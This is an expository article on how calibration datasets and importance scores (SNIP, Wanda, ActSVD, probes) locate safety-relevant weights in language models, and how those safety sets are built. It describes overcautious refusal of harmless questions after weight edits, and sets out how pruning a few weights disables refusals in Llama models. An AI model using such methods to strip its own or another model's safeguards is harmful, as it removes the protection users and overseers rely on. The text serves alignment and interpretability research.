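# Calibration datasets for telling safety-relevant weights from general-purpose weights in language models

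## What a calibration set is and what it is used to measure

A calibration set is a small collection of examples, often a hundred or so, that researchers run through a trained language model in order to measure something about its weights. The model does not learn from the examples. Engineers first used such sets to shrink neural networks without losing much quality. Since 2024 safety researchers have also used them to estimate which parts of a model's weights matter for safe behaviour, such as declining to help with a crime, and which matter for general ability, such as answering questions or writing code. They run one set for each kind of behaviour and compare the scores that the weights get on the two. ("Calibration" has another meaning in machine learning, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. That is a separate subject.)

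### Weights, activations, losses and gradients

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers called weights. If $x$ is the incoming list and $W$ is the matrix, the result is $y = Wx$, so each number in $y$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$. Training estimates the weights by comparing the model's predictions with real examples (Dell, 2024, *Deep Learning for Economists*).

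Activations are the numbers a model's layers produce as it processes a particular text. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations depend on the text. An engineer can therefore read the weights from the model's file, but has to run text through the model to see its activations.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a prompt with a known response, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that response. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.9, the loss on that word is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight grew slightly on its own. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the loss as a landscape over all the weights, in which training takes repeated steps down the steepest slope. A calibration run can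 compute the same slope, but the researcher only records it and does not change the weights.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes pre-training a model on a huge amount of text, then aligning it by tuning it on instructions with good answers and on human judgements of its replies. Alignment usually includes training the model to refuse harmful requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that simple manipulations, known as jailbreaks, still draw harmful answers from aligned models. Models can also over-refuse, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Training does not label the weights that produce refusals, and they are in the same matrices as the weights for everything else the model can do, so finding them requires measurement.

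### From compression to attribution

The measuring tools come from model compression. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) traces the field's history to work by Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1989. The two dominant methods are pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and quantization, which stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, at lower precision, for instance in 4 or 8 bits instead of the original 16.

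The term "calibration set" comes from quantization. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so an engineer has to decide what range those values should cover. In *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020), Wu, Judd and colleagues call this choice calibration. They run the trained network on sample data and set the range based on the values that occur, without further training. A range wide enough for the largest value leaves only coarse steps for the ordinary ones, while clipping a few extremes allows finer steps for the rest. What counts as extreme depends on the sample, which can be small. For image networks, *Neural Network Quantization with AI Model Efficiency Toolkit (AIMET)* (2022) gives the usual requirement as 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images.

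Pruning came to need examples for a related reason, which is that a weight's effect on the output depends on its input as well as its own size. The oldest rule of thumb is to remove the smallest weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) show why this can go wrong in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, using a case with two inputs. Suppose an output is the sum of two weighted inputs, with weights 1 and 2, and the inputs typically have sizes 100 and 1. The smaller weight then contributes 100 to the output and the larger one contributes 2, so removing the smaller weight does far more damage. Such differences occur in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times the typical size. Their method, Wanda, therefore judges each weight by both its own size and the size of its input, and it uses a calibration set to measure the input size.

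Williams and Aletras point out that pruning and quantization, when done without retraining, share one objective. The compressed matrix $\hat{W}$ should give nearly the same outputs as the original, so the method tries to keep

$$\|WX - \hat{W}X\|^2$$

small, where $X$ holds the activations from the calibration examples. No other text enters the formula. If a skill never comes up in the examples, the objective gives the method no direct reason to preserve it.

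Researchers working on general compression naturally chose general text for calibration. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) used 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens each from a large crawl of websites, so that the method would see nothing from the tasks on which they would later test the model. Sun and colleagues also took 128 segments from the same source, and that number became customary. Researchers also commonly believed that the exact examples hardly mattered, until Williams and Aletras tested this and found that the accuracy of compressed models could vary substantially with the choice of examples.

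Earlier work on image recognition hinted at this dependence. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) used the gradient on a single small batch of examples to estimate how much removing each connection would change the loss, before training the network. When the batch contained only one handwritten digit, the first-layer weights that survived formed the shape of that digit. For example, a batch of zeros kept the weights connected to the ring of the zero and removed most of those connected to the background. With a single image of an 8, the surviving weights matched that particular 8, while larger batches gave something close to the average of the whole training set. This suggests that a researcher can pick out the weights for a behaviour by choosing examples of it, although the scores may also reflect peculiarities of those examples.

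### Two sets, two rankings

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used Wanda and SNIP scores to find the weights on which a behaviour depends. They looked for these at the top of the ranking, whereas someone compressing a model looks at the bottom for weights to remove. Used this way, an importance score estimates how much the behaviour in the examples would change if the weight were removed.

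The method requires two calibration sets. The safety set pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the utility set pairs ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The method scores every weight on both sets by the same rule and ranks the weights separately for each set. Weights that score above a cut-off on the safety set form a safety region. The method then removes from this region every weight that also ranks high on the utility set. The remaining weights form a utility-isolated safety region, and they appear to matter for refusing and much less for anything in the utility set.

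The subtraction is there because refusing takes general ability. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five key steps to commit a fraud. To decline properly, the model has to recognise that the user wants a list of steps, know what fraud is and that it is illegal, and compose a reply in grammatical English. It would need much of the same ability to answer a request for five steps to bake bread. A weight that helps to form English sentences will score high on the safety set, since refusals are English sentences, but it will also score high on the utility set, so the subtraction removes it from the safety-relevant weights.

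Wei and colleagues' experiments on the 2023 Llama-2 chat models support this. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores without doing the subtraction, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. They suggest that a model damaged in this way loses its ability to refuse along with its ability to write properly. When they did the subtraction, removing the weights still broke the refusals, but accuracy stayed above 0.5. A high safety score alone is therefore poor evidence that a weight is specific to safety.

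Later studies have kept this design. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) applies the same scoring to two sets and the same subtraction. Orgad and colleagues use what they call "dual calibration datasets" on newer models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, but they study a different behaviour. Their target examples are harmful requests paired with harmful answers, so they look for weights that help the model comply, and removing those weights makes it safer. They found that about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights had a large effect, whereas Wei and colleagues had put their safety region at about 3 percent. These figures are compatible because they concern different behaviours in different models, but they show how much the result depends on what the examples contain.

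### Weights, neurons and weight directions

Researchers score three kinds of unit. The smallest is the single weight, one entry in the table.

A neuron is larger than a single weight. In a matrix, it is either a row, which holds all the weights that feed one output, or a column, which holds all the weights that multiply one input. In a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, it is one hidden unit.

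A weight direction spans the whole weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one components, each the product of one column of numbers and one row of numbers. Removing one component can slightly change almost every entry. Wei and colleagues find their directions by decomposing a layer's outputs on the calibration examples, so removing a direction stops the layer from producing one particular pattern of output.

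A percentage of weights is not comparable to a percentage of directions. Wei and colleagues report safety regions of about 3 percent of the weights and about 2.5 percent of the directions. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights but at most 4,096 directions, so 2.5 percent of its directions is roughly 100, and removing that many can alter nearly every weight in the matrix.

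Inconsistent vocabulary makes this worse. Wei and colleagues call a single weight a "neuron", so their "safety-critical neurons" are scattered entries in weight matrices. Sun and colleagues use the word for an output unit, which corresponds to a row. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets out the competing definitions and finds no consensus on which unit a safety region should consist of. Besides weights and neurons, it lists work that looks for safety in whole layers, or in the small add-on matrices that LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, trains in place of the full ones. "Rank" is also used inconsistently. In linear algebra, the rank of a matrix is the number of its independent directions. Wei and colleagues use the word for the directions themselves, which they call "a slight abuse of terminology", and *LSSF* (2026) still uses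 the term "safety-critical ranks".

### How researchers check a ranking

An importance score is only a prediction, so researchers test it by removing or altering the high-scoring units and seeing how the model's behaviour changes, using one measure for safety and another for general ability.

The usual safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. Wei and colleagues computed it by searching each reply for typical refusal phrases and counting the attack as successful if they found none. This method takes little compute, but it has a serious flaw in removal experiments. If the removal damages a model so badly that it writes gibberish, the reply contains no refusal phrases and counts as a successful attack. Orgad and colleagues instead used a classifier that rates each reply from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and whether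 it gave specific, relevant information, so gibberish scores low.

Researchers measure the altered model's general ability with standard benchmarks. Wei and colleagues averaged its accuracy on six sets of short questions that test reading comprehension, common sense and school science. Three of the sets offer two possible answers and three offer about four, so guessing would score roughly 0.375 on average. The unaltered 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.58, so a fall to 0.35 would bring it down to chance. Even a fall to 0.5 would erase more than a third of its lead over guessing, so it would be generous to describe that result as "utility retained".

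A short list of benchmarks can also miss other kinds of damage. Orgad and colleagues ran 17, including mathematics, programming and instruction following, and saw the largest drop in instruction following, which the six older tests do not cover. They found that the altered models had become overcautious and refused more harmless questions about personal finance. Neither the weights ranked just below the chosen ones nor a random set of similar size and magnitude reproduced the effect, which makes their ranking more credible. They claim only that the weights they found are necessary for the behaviour. Those weights do not produce it alone, and a model stripped of all its other weights collapses.

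Li and colleagues propose three conditions for a real safety region. Changing the region should change how safely the model behaves, constraining or removing it should leave other abilities intact, and researchers should find the same region whichever safety set they use. Attack success rates and general benchmarks test only the first two conditions, so a region can pass both tests even though a different set of harmful requests would have picked out different weights. Earlier studies mostly did not test the third condition. Some used a single set, and Wei and colleagues drew several samples without checking that the results agreed. When Li and colleagues compared regions from ten safety sets, they found only low to moderate overlap, measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of items that all the regions share divided by the number that appear in any of them.

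That result raises questions about the examples used to compute the scores. The first is how researchers choose the two sets, and how much the ranking changes when they choose differently. The second is what would make a hundred or so prompts and replies a fair sample of something as broad as "safe behaviour" or "general ability".

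## How examples become importance scores

To rank a model's weights, a researcher runs the calibration examples through the model and records a quantity such as the loss on the response, the size of the activations, or how well the activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The examples affect the ranking only through what is recorded. The same examples can therefore produce different rankings, and changing the examples can alter some rankings much more than others.

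### SNIP: the estimated change in loss

The most direct way to measure a weight's importance would be to set it to zero, run the examples again and see how much the loss changes. Lee and colleagues derive SNIP from this idea. They give every weight a switch, $c_j$, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent. The effect of weight $j$ is the loss with its switch on minus the loss with it off, while all the other switches stay on. Measuring this exactly for $m$ weights takes $m+1$ passes over the examples, which is impractical for a model with seven billion weights. So they let the switch take values between 0 and 1, and compute how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to move away from 1. One forward pass and one backward pass give this rate for every weight at once.

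Moving the switch shrinks the weight by a percentage, whereas an ordinary gradient describes the effect of adding a fixed amount to it. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows that the slope for the switch equals the weight times its gradient. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 gives −0.1, so removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1. A weight already close to zero gets a low score even if its gradient is large, because removing it changes very little.

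Wei and colleagues apply this to a language model by measuring the loss on each example, $\mathcal{L}(x)$, only over the response. The model reads the harmful request, but its ability to predict the words of that request does not count. The importance score for a weight $W_{ij}$ is then an average over the $n$ examples in the set:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

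SNIP therefore depends on the refusals' exact wording as well as the fact that they are refusals. The loss on a response is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a long refusal counts for more than a short one unless the program divides the sum by the number of tokens. Formatting matters too. Orgad and colleagues found that their scores worked substantially better without the chat template, the markup that shows a chat model where each speaker's turn begins. They suspect that including the template makes the scores partly pick out weights that process the markup.

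The score also depends on how confident the model is. Lee and colleagues designed SNIP for networks before training, when most predictions are poor and gradients are large. A well-aligned chat model may refuse with near certainty, which makes the gradient almost zero. Suppose the probability of refusing is $1/(1+e^{-w})$, where $w$ is a single weight with the value 4. The model refuses with probability 0.982, and the loss is 0.018. Setting $w$ to zero would lower the probability to 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.675. The SNIP score is only 0.072, about a ninth of the true effect, because the slope at $w=4$ is small.

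When the example is a real refusal, a gradient-based ranking of weights can depend more on the tokens the model was less sure of. An opening such as "I cannot" may decide whether the model refuses, but it adds little to the gradient if the model gives it a probability near 1. A less predictable choice of words later in the reply can add more.

### What the sign does

The product of a weight and its gradient varies from example to example, so the researcher has to combine these products into one score for each weight. Suppose a weight's product is +3 on one example and −3 on another. The average of the absolute values is 3, but the average of the signed values is 0. The table also includes two weights whose products are smaller and steadier.

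| Weight | Example 1 | Example 2 | Average of absolute values | Absolute value of average | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Wei and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, so they would rank weight A first. In the original version of SNIP, Lee and colleagues average the loss over the batch and then take the absolute value, so weight A scores zero and B and C tie for first place. The change of order comes from earlier work on attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) scored heads with a similar gradient and found it crucial to take the absolute value first, because otherwise strongly positive and strongly negative examples cancelled out.

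Orgad and colleagues keep the sign of the score for the behaviour they want to locate. A negative score means removing the weight would raise the loss on the response, so the weight supports that response, while a positive score means the weight works against it. They look for weights that support harmful answers, so in the table they would choose C but not B, although the unsigned rules do not distinguish the two.

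For general ability, they use absolute values to protect every weight with a large influence on ordinary tasks, regardless of the direction of that influence. They also consider the sign noisier and harder to interpret in this case. In their tests, signed scores for the target and unsigned scores for general ability gave the best trade-off. Signed scores also take less computation because their average can be computed from a single gradient of the average loss, while unsigned scores need a separate gradient for each example.

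Random noise tends to cancel out in the signed average but not in the unsigned one. If a weight contributes +1 or −1 at random, its signed average over 100 examples will typically be within about 0.1 of zero, and it tends to shrink further as the set grows. Its unsigned average stays at 1 regardless of the number of examples. A high unsigned score can therefore mean that the weight matters to the behaviour, or only that its effect varies a lot between examples. Some cancellation remains even with absolute values, because the gradient for each example sums over the tokens of the response, so opposite effects on two words of the same refusal still cancel.

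The choice between signed and unsigned scores can lead to quite different sets of weights. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights behind refusal in two ways, once with unsigned scores on refusals and once with signed scores on harmful answers. Removing either set had similar effects on the model's behaviour, yet in Llama 3.1 8B the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets was only 0.02 percent. This low figure does not show that the two scores disagree, because the first set was about 2,600 times as large as the second. Even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, the IoU would be only about 0.04 percent.

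Some methods do not average scores across examples. Li and colleagues describe SafeNeuron, a 2025 method that scores each neuron (a whole row or column of a matrix) by how much the model's internal representation changes when that neuron is removed. SafeNeuron lists the top neurons for each harmful request separately and keeps those that appear consistently across the requests. If a neuron must appear on every list, then, unlike with averaging, one unusual request can exclude it and adding requests can only shrink the selected region.

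### Wanda: the size of the input

Wanda needs no gradient. The researcher runs the examples forward through the model and records the inputs to each weight matrix. The score for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2 ,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the norm of input $j$, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all recorded tokens. If the input takes the values 4, −4 and 2 on three tokens, its norm is $\sqrt{16+16+4} = 6$. Wei and colleagues record only the tokens of the response, so that the scores concern the writing of the refusal and not the reading of the request.

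For example, an output might have three weights of sizes 2, 0.5 and 1. On the safety set, the norms of their inputs are 1, 6 and 1. On the utility set, the norms are 4, 1 and 2.

| Weight | Size | Input norm, safety set | Safety score | Input norm, utility set | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

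The second weight ranks first for safety and last for utility. It is the smallest of the three, and no weight changed between the two runs. Its position depends entirely on an input that is much larger during refusals than during ordinary answers. The first weight has a safety score of 2 and a utility score of 8, but these raw scores are hard to compare because a norm grows with the number of tokens in the set, so methods that use two sets normally compare rankings.

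Wanda ranks each weight only against the others that feed the same output, which are the weights in one row of the matrix. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better for language models than ranking a whole layer together, though they saw no such advantage in image classifiers. Taking the top few percent of every row also selects the same percentage of "safety" weights for every output in the model, including outputs that have nothing to do with refusing.

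The calibration set can affect a Wanda ranking only through the input norms. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the examples determine just 4,096 norms, one for each input. In SNIP, they determine a separate gradient for every weight. This probably helps explain why Li and colleagues found more overlap between Wanda regions from ten safety sets (IoU of 0.55 to 0.72) than between SNIP regions (0.28 to 0.46). Some of Wanda's stability comes from the weights' sizes, which the examples cannot change, so the higher overlap is weak evidence that Wanda identifies safety-relevant weights more reliably.

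The norm also doesn't show how activity is spread across tokens. An input that reaches 6 on a single token and stays at zero elsewhere has the same norm as the input with values 4, −4 and 2. Sun and colleagues tried other measures of size and found that this norm tended to work best for compression. When the norm is used to locate a behaviour, a few extreme tokens can determine a weight's rank.

If only the weight $W_{ij}$ is set to zero, the layer's output changes by exactly $W_{ij}X_j$, and the size of that change is the weight's Wanda score. When several weights are removed, the size of the combined change may not equal the sum of their scores. For example, if two inputs always have the same value, with a norm of 10, and their weights are 1 and −1, each weight scores 10. Removing either weight alone changes the output, but removing both changes nothing because their contributions always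 cancel.

SparseGPT, an earlier pruning method, uses the matrix $X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are tokens and the columns are inputs. The diagonal entries hold the squared size of each input, and the off-diagonal entries record which inputs rise and fall together. Sun and colleagues show that dropping the off-diagonal entries and a small stabilising term turns SparseGPT's score into the square of Wanda's. Wanda therefore avoids inverting a large matrix, but it treats the inputs as unrelated.

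Researchers usually run Wanda in stages. Sun and colleagues remove weights from the early layers first, then recompute the activations before scoring the later ones, and Wei and colleagues also work through the model block by block. This makes sense for compression, since the later layers will receive the altered inputs, but it complicates attribution. The scores in later layers partly reflect a model that has already lost some of its weights.

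The Wanda score does not take the loss into account. If an input is large during refusals, the score is the same whether the input helps to produce them or only responds to polite phrasing.

### ActSVD: patterns in the output

ActSVD, which Wei and colleagues devised, ranks weight directions instead of single weights. It starts with the layer's outputs on the response tokens, $Z = WX$, where each column of $X$ is the input for one token and each column of $Z$ is the output. A singular value decomposition then writes these outputs as a sum of patterns:

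$$WX = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each $u_k$ is a pattern across the layer's outputs, $v_k$ gives the strength of that pattern on each token, and $\sigma_k$ is its overall size. The patterns are at right angles to one another, and the largest comes first. ActSVD puts the top $r$ patterns side by side in a matrix $U$ and uses the projection $UU^\top$, which keeps the part of any output that these patterns can express and discards the rest. Applying it to the weights gives

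$$\widehat{W} = UU^\top W .$$

The matrix $\widehat{W} = UU^\top W$ reproduces the original outputs $WX$ with the smallest total squared error, $\|WX-\widehat{W}X\|_F^2$, of any matrix with rank $r$ or less. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem of 1936, keeping a matrix's top $r$ patterns gives its best rank-$r$ approximation. For $WX$, that approximation is $UU^\top WX$, which is the output of $\widehat{W}$. No other weight matrix of rank $r$ or less can do better, because its outputs also have rank at most $r$.

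Suppose a layer with two outputs gives $(5, 5)$ on one token and $(1, -1)$ on another. The main pattern, in which both outputs rise together, has a squared size of 50. The second, in which one rises as the other falls, has a squared size of 2. If ActSVD keeps only the main pattern, the first token still gets $(5, 5)$, but the second gets $(0, 0)$. The squared error is 2, which equals the squared size of the dropped pattern.

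Unlike Wanda, ActSVD uses the actual inputs for each token, so it accounts for inputs that vary together. Wei and colleagues contrast it with two earlier compression methods that decompose a rescaled weight matrix. ASVD multiplies each column by a number based on the typical size of its input, so it loses the relations between inputs. FWSVD scales each row according to squared gradients, so its scaling depends on the loss. Wei and colleagues did not build a loss-based version of ActSVD because taking gradients through a projection is mathematically awkward.

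ActSVD ranks directions by how much output they carry on the calibration examples. A high-ranking direction may have little to do with refusing, since any fluent English reply uses some of the same large patterns. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, removing only the top direction of 4,096 in the safety ranking reduced average accuracy on the general tests to 0.38, about the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues therefore project out the directions that also matter on the utility set before they call the remainder safety-critical.

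### Decomposing the covariance of activations

A related group of methods starts from the inputs. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) run harmful prompts through an aligned model and compute $C = XX^\top$ from each layer's inputs $X$, which they call an unnormalised covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the squared size of each input, and the other entries show how pairs of inputs vary together. The researchers then decompose $WC$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, and treat the directions with the largest singular values as relevant to safety and those with the smallest as irrelevant.

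$WC$ gives more weight to input directions with large activations than ActSVD's $WX$ does, because the activations enter $WC$ twice. If the activations along one direction are ten times as large as those along another, the first direction counts ten times as much in $WX$ and a hundred times as much in $WC$. The top of the ranking therefore depends even more on the largest activations, and the truncated result no longer has the smallest possible output error.

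Zhang and colleagues also do not subtract the average activation, which is a standard step in computing a covariance. An input with the same large value on every token therefore gets a very large entry in $C$, even though its ordinary covariance is zero. Language models have a few unusually large inputs, so a leading direction may reflect a constant feature of the model's processing. Testing whether that direction is related to safety would require a comparison with harmless prompts, which the decomposition does not include.

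Zhang and colleagues use harmful prompts without refusals as calibration examples, so the activations come from reading a request, not answering it. They reason that such prompts trigger the model's safety mechanism. That is plausible, but the prompts also trigger the processing the model uses for questions about chemistry or computers.

The number of tokens also limits $C$. Zhang and colleagues treat directions in which $C$ is zero as safe for later training, since changes there do not affect the outputs on the calibration prompts. With 4,096 inputs and only 2,000 recorded tokens, $C$ must be zero in at least 2,096 independent directions because there are too few tokens to span the space. A different harmful prompt might well produce inputs along some of these directions.

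Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, use harmful prompts paired with refusals and combine the activation covariance with a gradient. They argue that safety information is spread over many individual weights, and that a change of coordinates can gather it into fewer numbers. They take the main activation patterns, $U$, from the covariance and rewrite the weight matrix as $\widetilde{W} = WU$, so that each column corresponds to a pattern instead of a single input dimension.

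An output might have weights 3 and 1 on two inputs that are always equal during refusals. In the new coordinates, one coefficient multiplies the sum of the inputs and the other multiplies their difference. The difference is always zero during refusals, so only the first coefficient contributes to the output, whereas both weights contributed in the original coordinates.

Kim and colleagues then score each coefficient by summing the absolute value of its gradient over the examples in the safety set. SNIP would also multiply by the coefficient itself. Without that multiplication, the score estimates the effect of changing the coefficient slightly rather than removing it, which suits their purpose of choosing what to freeze during fine-tuning. Freezing 10 percent of the new coefficients preserved safety better than freezing half of the ordinary weights. Using the gradient also gives a low score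 to a large pattern that has no influence on the refusal, which ranking by activation size alone would score highly.

### Probes: telling harmful prompts from harmless ones

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see what information they contain, without changing the model. For a safety probe, the calibration set consists of prompts labeled harmful or harmless, and no responses are needed.

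Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, use probes to score the hidden units of feed-forward layers. They run each prompt through the model and record the highest activation that each neuron reaches on any token, because an average over the prompt might dilute the response to a few telling words. For each set of neurons in a layer, they train a linear classifier that predicts whether the prompt is harmful:

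$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the list of highest activations, $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The score for neuron $i$ is $w_i$. The method rescales the scores within each layer so that layers are comparable, then keeps the neurons with unusually high positive scores. Higher activity in these neurons raises the classifier's estimated probability that a prompt is harmful.

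These scores respond to any difference between the two groups of prompts. Behrouzi and colleagues took harmful questions from three collections and an equal number of harmless prompts from Natural Reasoning, a set of reasoning problems. A classifier could separate these partly by subject, style or length. Length matters directly when the method records each neuron's highest activation, since a longer prompt gives the neuron more chances to reach a high value. Harmless prompts on the same subjects and of similar length would make the scores easier to interpret.

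Even a perfect classifier shows only that the information is present. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes to the next layer, so a signal from an early layer can remain readable in many later layers, even if the model doesn't use it there to decide whether to refuse.

Wei and colleagues used 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions to train and test a classifier, or probe, for each of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. They ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on instructions held back from training. About half the probes scored above 95 percent, and the worst scored 78 percent. Because nearly all the probes could separate harmful from harmless instructions, their accuracy does little to show which heads matter. At the same level of general accuracy, removing the top-ranked heads affected refusals less than removing individual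 weights chosen by SNIP, excluding utility weights. The comparison is not entirely fair to probes, because removing a head removes many weights at once and is much less precise. But it shows that heads whose probes predicted harmfulness well did not isolate safety.

Orgad and colleagues found a similar separation when they removed weights that support harmful answers. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. Detecting harm and acting on it evidently depend on partly different weights, so a probe trained to detect harm can miss the weights that control how the model acts on it. NeST avoids some of this difficulty because it applies further safety training to the chosen neurons, which can work even if those neurons did not produce the model's earlier refusals.

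### Why scores miss backups

SNIP and Wanda both estimate the effect of removing one weight while keeping all the others. If two parts of a model can do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, so both can get low scores even though the model needs at least one of them.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes an example in a small model. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and uses what came after it to make a prediction. The model reached about 98 percent accuracy with its strongest induction head working alone, and also about 98 percent with only that head removed, because the weaker heads together made up for the loss. A test that removes one head at a time would therefore make the strongest head look almost irrelevant.

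Michel and colleagues saw the same problem in larger models of the time. In one part of a translation model, removing a single head significantly changed translation quality for only 8 of 96 heads, and for half of those the quality improved. Far fewer heads could be removed together than one would expect from these results. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the model, performance held up only until about 20 percent were gone and then fell sharply. In BERT, an early language model, the limit was about 40 percent.

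They also found that choosing which heads to remove first by gradient score worked better than choosing by the measured effect of removing each head alone. So a more exact single-removal test would not necessarily give a better ranking, because it still wouldn't measure what happens when several parts are removed together.

One possible reason safety regions are hard to locate is that other neurons may take over a region's function when it is frozen or otherwise constrained. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. If it is right, two safety datasets could identify different weights that serve the same function, and low overlap between the regions would not mean that either ranking was wrong.

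The practical remedy is to use the quick score as a filter, then actually remove the top candidates as a group. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) does this for attention heads in a model that makes decisions about patients' notes. The researchers use a gradient score to screen all 1,600 heads and select 40 for each decision, plus 16 that have ranked high overall. They then replace the selected heads' output with its average over the note and measure how much of the model's preference for its decision disappears. The gradient score matched these measured effects only moderately well, so they judge every set of heads by measuring its effect directly.

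They also point out that some heads will always rank highest among 1,600, even when none is special. To correct for this, they subtract each head's importance on a group of control events, which removes heads that matter everywhere. As a check, they compared two halves of the control events, which should not differ, and the method selected no heads.

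## Choosing the examples that stand for safety

To build a safety set, a researcher chooses a source of harmful requests, a source of refusals and a rule for discarding faulty pairs, then decides which tokens to score and how to format the text. These choices determine which behaviour the ranking describes.

### Where the requests come from

Wei and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of 520 short, direct instructions to do something harmful. They used 420 for scoring and the other 100 for testing. Because the test requests come from the same collection, a good result shows that the ranking carries over to similar requests, but doesn't show whether it carries over to vaguer or more indirect ones. Orgad and colleagues also scored weights on AdvBench but tested on HEx-PHI, a separate collection that sorts requests into 11 kinds of harm.

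PKU-SafeRLHF gives a researcher more control because it marks each answer as safe or unsafe and labels the kind of harm and its severity. It is mainly a dataset for training models on human preferences, so it stores two answers to each request. Li and colleagues drew nine of their ten mixed safety sets from it for most of the methods they tested. For Wanda, SNIP and SafeNeuron, they used only examples at the highest severity level.

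They also built sets that each covered a single kind of harm, but a shortage of examples limited which sets they could build. Wanda and SNIP needed 128 examples per set, and for these they used five categories at the highest severity: cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence. SafeNeuron needed 200 per set. The highest severity level did not contain enough, so they added the next level down, which gave them 12 categories. For a method that needs 2,000 examples, they could not find enough data to build single-category sets. A researcher may therefore have to accept milder requests to cover more kinds of harm, and two such sets can then differ in severity as well as subject.

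The categories also overlap. Orgad and colleagues note that a request for malware that steals personal data belongs under both malware and privacy. When they built sets for one kind of harm, they had a language model assign every applicable category to each AdvBench request, then checked by hand that no examples of the category they planned to test on remained. Without that step, a ranking could appear to carry over from one kind of harm to another only because the two sets shared requests.

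*LSSF* kept only the requests in PKU-SafeRLHF whose two stored answers were both labelled "unsafe", to make sure that the requests themselves were harmful. This is a sensible check, since a harmless question is unlikely to get two unsafe answers. But it also favours requests that tend to get past a model's safety training. If the models that wrote the stored answers reliably refused a request, the filter would exclude it, even though it might be a very clear example of something a model should refuse.

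### Who writes the refusals

Wei and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model write the refusals. They collected 7,220 pairs from the 420 requests, or about 17 refusals per request, and sampled 128 pairs to compute the scores. If the pairs are spread evenly over the requests, such a sample contains only about 110 different requests, because some appear more than once.

*LSSF* likewise uses refusals generated by the model under study. Orgad and colleagues do the same for harmful answers, which they take from a copy of each model with its refusals disabled. A model's own responses are useful because they are text it does produce, so the activations resemble those in ordinary use.

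Many studies instead use refusals generated by a different model from the one being scored. Wei and colleagues describe collecting refusals only from the 7-billion-parameter model, although they also score the weights of the 13-billion-parameter one. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) uses the Llama-2 refusals to score the weights of Llama 3. Li and colleagues apply Wei and colleagues' set to models from the Mistral and Qwen families.

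Borrowing refusals directly affects loss-based scores such as SNIP. If a borrowed refusal opens with a long apology that the model would rarely write, the loss is high even though the model would have refused. Much of the gradient then reflects the choice of one polite phrase over another. Wanda does not use the loss, but it still records activations while the model processes text it would not have generated.

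When a model is nearly certain of its own refusal, that text produces almost no gradient. Using a refusal written by another model avoids this problem, but the larger gradient may come from the unfamiliar wording and have little to do with the decision to refuse.

Chhabra and Khalili's results suggest that refusals written by one model can help identify safety-relevant weights in another. When they used the Llama-2 set to decide which weights of Llama 3 to keep during compression, the compressed model refused harmful requests more reliably than one compressed with ordinary instructions. But the two calibration sets differed in both their requests and their responses, so the improvement may have come mostly from the harmful requests rather than the refusals. They also did not test refusals written by Llama 3 for comparison.

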